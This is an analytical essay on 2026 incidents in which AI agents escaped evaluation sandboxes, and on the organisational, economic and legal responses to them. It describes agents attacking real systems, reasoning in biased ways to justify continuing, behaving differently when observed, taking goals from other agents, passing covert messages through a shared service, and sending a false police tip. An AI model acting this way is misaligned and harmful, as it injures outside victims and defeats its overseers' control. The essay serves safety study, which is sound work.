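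Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew part of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now also attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

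The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

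In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped by itself, but when similar experiments reran the scenario, the model carried on in most runs. Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It accepted that its target was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It was much less likely to proceed when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

The revised account is more convincing than the first but doesn't entirely replace it. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection made it possible for Claude to harm people, and the misalignment explains why it went ahead.

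Faulty training may have caused that misalignment. Models sometimes learn to earn their reward without doing the task as intended, which developers call reward hacking. To study its effects, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than Anthropic's released models.

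The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not how much flawed training contributed to the actual incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and the behaviour had not become more common as training went on.

The case is stronger at OpenAI. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information they should not have. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI also attributes it to the models' tendency to persist at impossible tasks and adopt goals from other agents. One agent that had hesitated over an unauthorised action went ahead after another agent gave it permission.

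OpenAI's technical report calls all this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which seems too generous. A blocked route to the answer and an agent that would not give up also appear in AISI's faulty tasks and in most of Anthropic's incidents, where Claude could not reach its intended target or could not abandon the exercise. Evaluators run very large numbers of difficult tests, and some will always be broken. A container for this kind of work should be able to withstand an agent looking for another way in when the intended route is blocked.

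A third explanation is that the agents had become too capable for the isolation around them. It fits OpenAI's case best, since agents there found and combined previously unknown flaws, which correct settings alone would not have stopped. It fits Anthropic's incidents poorly, because Claude left through an open connection and then used only basic methods. At AISI, the agents' growing ability had made a policy on internet access inadequate, rather than a technical barrier.

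In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. The problem continued after the repairs made that summer. Green notes that in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside the company by an indirect route.

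Green worries more specifically about agents that have separate sandboxes but share something they can all write to. Willison (2026) quotes him pointing out that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another this way and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this the ingredients of a computer worm, a program that spreads by getting each machine it infects to pass it on. Personal assistants that read the same email and documents would also provide those ingredients, even if a developer had perfectly isolated each assistant from the computer it runs on.

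## How do people and organisations make containment hold or fail?

In several of the 2026 incidents, people kept a weak container in use because they had misjudged it. AISI's staff had accepted open internet access on the evidence of older models, and OpenAI's staff restarted their tests after repairing a service that agents had knocked out. The organisation running a container has to settle at least four matters before a test begins:

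- who may open a channel, for instance by giving a test access to the internet
- who reads the alerts, and how soon
- who can stop a run, including at night and against the wishes of the team that wants the result
- who may restart it, and what they need to know first

A laboratory can leave any of these unsettled for months without noticing, because the question comes up only when an alert arrives.

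### The dangers on the 2017 list

Babcock and colleagues expected much of the trouble to have ordinary human causes. The very high stakes of AGI research put people under stress, which leads them to make more mistakes. An employee might release the system on purpose, for ideological reasons. A laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. The system might also persuade the people guarding it to let it out, as the people playing the AI tried to do in the AI-box experiments.

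They added that an action that frees a system can look harmless. Someone without the right expertise may not realise that plugging in a cable matters, so a system could get help from a person who never decided to release it. But they thought the problem was easier than ordinary corporate security in one way, because only a few people would need to deal with the AGI directly, and the laboratory could screen and train them carefully.

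That last assumption is less plausible now that large numbers of employees work with their company's models every day. Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

The February 2026 exercise in which Claude carried out a harmful request began when a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The email read like a normal request for a favour between colleagues, and the employee ran the prompt. Staff later shared the prompt in an internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat.

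The developers' accounts of the 2026 incidents don't describe any employee deliberately releasing a model, or any model persuading staff to open its container. The best-documented human failures are mistakes and missed warnings. The absence of deliberate release and persuasion from these accounts is only weak evidence that they are rare, because spies and saboteurs try not to be noticed.

### Why people stop reading warnings

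False alarms might lead developers to ignore tripwires. Something similar happened with Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Within weeks of launch, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to these requests, which it calls "approval fatigue".

Most of what a programming tool asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But this is also why users get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. Suppose a user receives 50 requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves everything unread will approve a dangerous request about once every 20 working days, and may not find out. On nearly all the other days, reading carefully brings no visible benefit.

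Anthropic found that experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They watch for signs that the agent is going off course instead of checking each step. This still takes skill and attention, and it gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

Asking less often is a better remedy. In the example, the 84% reduction that Anthropic achieved with a sandbox would cut the daily requests from 50 to 8. Those 8 should also be more worth checking, because they concern actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

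Security staff face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Irregular, a testing company, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the incidents in its environments occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The tests ask a model to attack a simulated target, so most monitoring tools also flag the permitted attacks. Suppose a monitor catches every real incident and gives a false alarm in 1% of runs. Over 10,000 runs, staff would receive about 100 false alarms and at most one real one, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right about 99% of the time.

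Anthropic's reviewers made this kind of mistake with training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each task that the automated checks flagged. In some cases reviewers dismissed real flaws as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It is now making flags harder for reviewers to dismiss.

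### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

OpenAI staff noticed warning signs well before the Hugging Face break-in, but this information did not reach the people who later needed it. In late May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access.

According to OpenAI, a security tool detected unusual activity inside the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

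After the package service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

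Staff thought they were dealing with an ordinary intrusion, so they made the usual repairs, which close the flaw and lock the intruder out. But OpenAI was about to run the same kind of agent again, on tasks that gave it the same reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour may not fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. For example, a security engineer might notice the compromised server but need an alignment researcher to recognise that the model had learned to cheat.

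On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. The responders on 27 June had already linked the activity to a particular evaluation, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Even allowing for hindsight, they had enough information to stop the run, but no rule required them to.

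A stricter rule would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate even earlier. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent with an impossible task tried to get online and failed. In *What Happened*, thezvi argues that developers should treat any such attempt as a very general failure, even if it had no chance of working, because it reveals something about the model. Under this rule, developers would also have to investigate a great many attempts that came to nothing, and thezvi grants that if they respond by retraining the model, they risk teaching it to evade their monitors.

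### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it?

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rule also applies to training runs. The monitoring system is supposed to send its alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

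Under the rule, an alert that nobody can explain is reason enough to stop a run, so staff now have to explain the alert if they want to continue. In June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run, and an unclear alert did not count as one.

OpenAI's timeline for 19 July gives some idea of how much pausing sooner could help. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come before they gained that access.

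But the responders did not know at first which activity had set off the alert, so they could not have paused it at 12:33 without stopping much else. OpenAI is therefore developing tools to find and halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or task. A company that decides to shut down a model may also have trouble finding every copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the break-in by 23 July, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

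False alarms will also make the rule harder to follow. If each of the 100 false alarms in the earlier example took half an hour to rule out, staff would spend 50 hours on them for every 10,000 runs, which a large company could spare. The greater danger is that responders will expect another false alarm and spend the half hour looking for a reason to dismiss it. OpenAI reduces this risk by applying the rule only to the most severe alerts, but someone must first decide which alerts those are.

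It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. With automation, a shutdown doesn't depend on someone who may be tired or worried about annoying colleagues. But the monitor's mistakes become more consequential, because no person reviews them before they take effect.

OpenAI has published less about restarting. It plans to clarify who can isolate a system, who can notify outsiders and who can approve a restoration. After the July incident, it decided whether to resume each kind of work separately, and did not automatically clear its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

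The authority to restart a run should probably be more restricted than the authority to stop one. An unnecessary stop wastes time and computing power, but restarting too early may repeat the original failure. The team waiting for the results has the strongest motive to resume, so it should not be able to approve the restart alone. On 7 July, the most useful requirement would have been to ask every team that had worked with the agents what it had seen.

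### A misunderstanding between two companies

The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July.

Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations or more, so it has little time to discover mistakes in the set-up. For one scenario, its engineers invented a company name and did not discover that it matched a real but little-known website. Even a thorough check could become outdated, because people register new websites all the time. Irregular now plans to repeat such checks before each run and to agree with its customers on a written account of each test's set-up and assumptions.

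In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations, after the tests had finished. A test in which every target is fictional can seem low-risk, so an organisation is likely to focus on other things.

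Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators confirm the isolation before each one.
- Evaluators check that every task has a solution.
- Every prompt sets out which targets and actions the exercise allows.
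- A monitor follows the run as it happens, and a violation ends the run and alerts a person.

The guidance on prompts recommends that evaluators write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody gives the model internet access by mistake, the second sentence becomes false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction not to access the internet would still apply.

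Anthropic also said that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible policy when companies divide work, because it gives each less reason to assume that the other has checked. The companies still need to agree on the cause. Irregular maintains that the scenario with the real company's name revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, whereas Anthropic concluded in September that Opus 4.7 had been reckless in attacking a company it recognised as real. Fixing the network would be enough if Irregular is right, but not if Anthropic is.

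The people affected also depend on the developer to find a failure and tell them. After discovering its first three incidents in July, Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations within a few days. It took longer to tell the Philadelphia police about a homicide tip that Claude had invented. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Claude had sent the tip in July and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

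### What carries over from biology laboratories

Biologists have been containing dangerous pathogens for much longer than developers have been containing AI. They assign laboratories a biosafety level from 1 to 4, and at level 4 staff handle the deadliest pathogens in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. These levels resemble light, medium and heavy containment, but biologists, unlike AI developers, usually know roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before they choose a level.

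Some of the worst leaks came from poor communication. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it. The supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in July, because other people had seen the danger but the record the leaders were working from did not mention it.

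A 2014 accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is closer to Anthropic's case. Staff thought they had killed the bacteria in some anthrax samples and sent them to laboratories with weaker protection. Their method did not reliably kill spores, and dozens of workers may have been exposed to live ones, though nobody fell ill. The receiving laboratories had taken precautions suited to the dead bacteria they thought they had.

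Dangerous biological agents have also been released deliberately. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. US rules now require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. An AI developer could do the same for staff who can access model weights or change a container's network settings.

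Independent approval would also transfer well. Under long-standing US guidelines, a biosafety committee reviews certain genetic experiments, and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution. A similar committee could decide whether to restart a dangerous AI evaluation, though it would need to work much faster than most committees.

The comparison with pathogens is limited because an AI system may read its safety procedures, search for weaknesses in them, leave advice for later systems, or behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. A pathogen can escape through a torn glove, but it doesn't search for one. Biologists can therefore learn something about next year's risk from the number of accidents in previous years, but AI developers learn much less from a year without incidents, because next year's model may find weaknesses that this year's missed.

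Staff in a biology laboratory also have a stronger personal reason to follow the rules, because they are often the first people a leak would infect. When an AI agent leaves its sandbox, the victims may be at a company the developer's staff have never heard of. But AI developers have the advantage of being able to restore a model to an earlier state and replay an incident many times, as Anthropic did.

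### Are accidents inevitable?

Accident researchers have long disagreed about whether good organisation can make a hazardous system safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

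Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres did dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few disasters. The researchers, whose approach became known as high-reliability theory, credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors and a willingness to let the person who knows most make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations without asking a superior.

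The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fitted better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support high-reliability theory. But Sagan found a long series of close calls, and the organisations involved had often played down their failures instead of learning from them.

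The OpenAI incident supports Perrow's argument about complexity. OpenAI had set up the package service partly as a protection, so that sandboxes would not have to contact outside sites directly, but it became the agents' main route to the internet.

The accident supports Perrow less on coupling. Staff had nearly six weeks between the first sightings of the message board and the July outage, then several more days before the break-in. An organisation with the habits of an aircraft carrier could have used that time, so calling the accident inevitable would be too generous. By 19 July, however, agents were extending their access within hours of the alert. If agents keep getting faster, people will have less time to intervene, and more incidents may resemble the ones Perrow had in mind.

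Perrow saw a dilemma about authority: people close to a complex system need freedom to respond to surprises, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central rules because there is no time to deliberate. Containment can partly resolve this because stopping and restarting are separate decisions. A developer can let many people stop a run but require central approval to restart it. This works for a test, which can usually wait, but would work less well for an agent that a hospital or power company was depending on when it was stopped.

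The carrier's record may also be hard to copy. Navies refined their procedures over decades and many generations of sailors, while an AI developer may have a new model within months. Anthropic reports that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in its incidents. Practising for familiar failures is still worthwhile, but staff also need permission to stop work when they see something the drills didn't cover.

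### Can staff raise the alarm?

A junior employee will use the power to stop a run only if managers support people who stop one and turn out to be wrong. Employees also need to know whom they may tell when their own managers do not act. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets Anthropic staff share confidential information with the outside investigators. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and covers the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, so it is much narrower than a general right to raise concerns.

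What OpenAI staff may tell an outside evaluator became part of a public dispute. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

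The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public statements who is right. A developer has good reasons to control details that could help someone attack its systems or steal its weights, and an employee with a real safety concern can still break a reasonable rule. But colleagues who cannot tell what they are allowed to say may keep quiet, even if the company did not intend that. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and through which channel, would protect both the information and the people who report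 a problem.

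## What can make competing developers contain their models?

Even a developer with attentive staff and good procedures may contain its models less carefully than it should, because it pays for the container while much of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. Economists call this kind of cost to outsiders an externality, and it would give even a developer with no rivals a reason to spend less on safety.

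Competing developers might all prefer that everyone contain their models carefully, yet each may fear falling behind if it does so alone.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this fear into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. The model covers precautions of every kind, including containment. It has these variables:

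- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

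Suppose two teams are competing, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and no disaster happens, so each has an expected value of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, the less safe team wins 68% of the time. Its expected value rises to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544, and its rival's falls to 0.32. The rival then has a reason to cut its own precautions.

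The cutting stops at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. The price is an extra risk ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when:

s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

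If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example it is 1/2, so disaster happens half the time. Each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it would be with complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
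|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when winning depends much more on capability than on risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

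The effect of knowledge is more surprising. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

s = lead/e

With enmity at 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. Two teams are on average a third apart in this example, so the average safety level is a third and the probability of disaster is two thirds. A close race is dangerous, but teams take fewer risks when they don't know how close it is.

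### How far to trust the model

The 50% in the first row depends heavily on μ, which sets how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If μ were 2 instead of 1, the same two teams would choose complete safety and the probability of disaster would be zero. If μ were close to 0, they would take no precautions. Nobody has measured μ for real AI developers, so the 50% is not a forecast.

Another assumption in the model is that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. This is sometimes wrong for containment. For example, Claude Code's sandbox let the agent work with fewer interruptions. The race in the model also has only one winner and one possible accident, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months, and an accident short of disaster can drive away customers or bring a lawsuit while the race continues. These differences probably make the real incentives less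 bleak than those in the table, although the basic temptation to trade safety for progress remains.

The model is more useful for working out what might help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. They also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. In the two-team example, a rule that kept both teams at a safety level of at least 0.9 would cut the probability of disaster from 50% to 10%. It would also raise each team's expected value from 0.25 to 0.45, so both should want the rule.

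Each developer would still be tempted to break an agreement to contain its models, so an inspector has to check compliance. The inspector would need to be careful about what becomes public, because in the model of a race between developers, knowledge of rivals' capabilities is what adds danger. Evidence that a rival's containers are sound could reassure a developer, but evidence that the rival's models have nearly caught up could make the developer hurry.

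### California's disclosure law

No US federal law sets a minimum standard of containment. The closest law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first law on the safety of the most advanced models.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. It does not tell them to use a sandbox or disconnect a test from the internet. Large developers must also send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), these summaries are due every three months or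 on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Such reporting on internal use is unusual, and it is valuable because a developer may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the statute counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company that injures nobody would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to defeat the developer's controls. That category applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

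Lawmakers had considered a stricter bill. Amendments listed in a California State Assembly analysis narrowed some kinds of incident to those that do harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Contractors matter here because outside companies build and run some of the most dangerous tests. The strictest duties cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

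The law's ban on false statements may have more effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer that promises to isolate its tests and knowingly doesn't therefore takes a legal risk, but it could reduce that risk by promising less.

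Competitors learn little from the incident reports and internal-use assessments, which are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Confidentiality protects details that an attacker could use and keeps rivals from learning about one another's capabilities. But it also keeps a careful developer from knowing whether the others are being careful too.

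### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers it runs on. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

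A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and lists sandboxes among the protections. This is the closest any rule described here comes to explicitly recommending containment.

The Act's coverage of models that never reach customers is less certain. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has to consider the risks before release. A model kept for purely internal work may fall outside the Act altogether. The experimental models in the 2026 incidents were borderline cases.

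### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

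The accord also has a clause about containment, though it doesn't use the word. The companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

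Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards are also internal, so two companies could pass their audits with containers of very different strength. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments is to publish their findings. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

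The accord is entirely voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In the race model, an unenforced promise does not change the equilibrium. The accord could still have some effect in practice, since six rivals have publicly and simultaneously accepted the same duties, and the text acknowledges that making those duties law may eventually make sense.

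Mascellino adds that the six companies will meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. These meetings could become the most practical part of the accord if the companies use them to warn one another about failures. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A warning about a failed container can help a competitor fix the same weakness, but it may also reveal how capable the escaping agents were.

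### Suing after a failure

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the conduct and remove the danger.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. The office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening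 does not define a loss of control, so the number may include events much less serious than July's.

No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Barmann, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of the container, because if every laboratory has the problem, each has a reason to expect it.

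Lawsuits can give developers a reason to contain their models by making them pay for harm to outsiders. A successful suit against one company would also give its competitors a reason to be careful, so careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage. But courts act after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. The threat of a suit may also make developers less willing to disclose incidents, since their disclosures could be used as evidence against them.

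### What an outside investigator needs

The best public example of outside checking is the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited the inquiry, and two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at the company for six days over three visits.

OpenAI and the investigators had planned only two days. After the first visit, the investigators had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the records it gave them, so OpenAI invited them back to resolve those questions. The investigators then reported that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set on a third visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have relied on less complete records, and their readers might not have known that anything was missing.

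The team ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI gave METR the roughly $400,000 of computing credits used for the analysis and experiments, and METR took no other payment.

An obvious objection to the terms is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the inquiry's scope. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July 2026, which left out the agents' behaviour during training in the spring and the later takeover of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's planned repairs were also out of scope, so the inquiry cannot establish whether the container is now sound. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims.

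OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the terms. It limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR added a useful safeguard by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the text mentions it. Readers therefore know roughly how much the redactions matter, though they have to trust METR on this.

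METR was also under a subtler pressure because it was there by invitation. It acknowledges knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again, and says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next inquiry is only partly independent.

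Legal power doesn't guarantee access to evidence. The California Attorney General's Office says its subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, three invited researchers saw far more of the evidence than the state did.

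A better arrangement would give investigators METR's access and expertise, along with a legal right to choose the dates, inspect the repairs and publish anything that would not help an attacker. Someone other than the developer would provide their money and computing power. These inquiries should also be routine, because outsiders invited only after a public failure learn nothing about the containers that appear to be working.

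### Weights that anyone can download

All these measures act on the developer, so they are much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and give it whatever access they like. The developer can't monitor those copies, repair them or switch them off. Users can also train away the model's refusals, so protections inside the model may not last.

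Users can of course contain their own copies, and many will. But suppose 1,000 groups each run a dangerous model and each has a 99% chance of containing it properly. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

About ten of the groups would be expected to fail. Restricting downloads to approved people does little if one of them shares the file. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly.

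Publishing weights helps with the checking described above, because researchers can study the model in their own containers for as long as they like, without an invitation or a developer's redactions. They still can't see what happened inside the company during training. Published weights may also help weaker developers catch up, and in the race model the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

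The developer's last chance to contain such a model is before publication. It would need to test the model as its least careful users might run it, with the safeguards removed and good tools attached. Even then, people who download the model may combine it with better tools a year later, and the developer cannot recall the copies if its safety margin turns out to be too small.

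## What is lost by containing too early or too late?

People who disagree about whether containment is premature are often talking about different dates: when engineers start developing containers, when a developer puts a particular model into one, or when it later loosens or lifts the restrictions. A developer can be early with one of these and late with another. OpenAI had developed both a sandbox and a way to monitor its models' reasoning before July 2026, but it was late in applying the monitoring, which did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also lifted a restriction too soon when it restarted those evaluations on 7 July.

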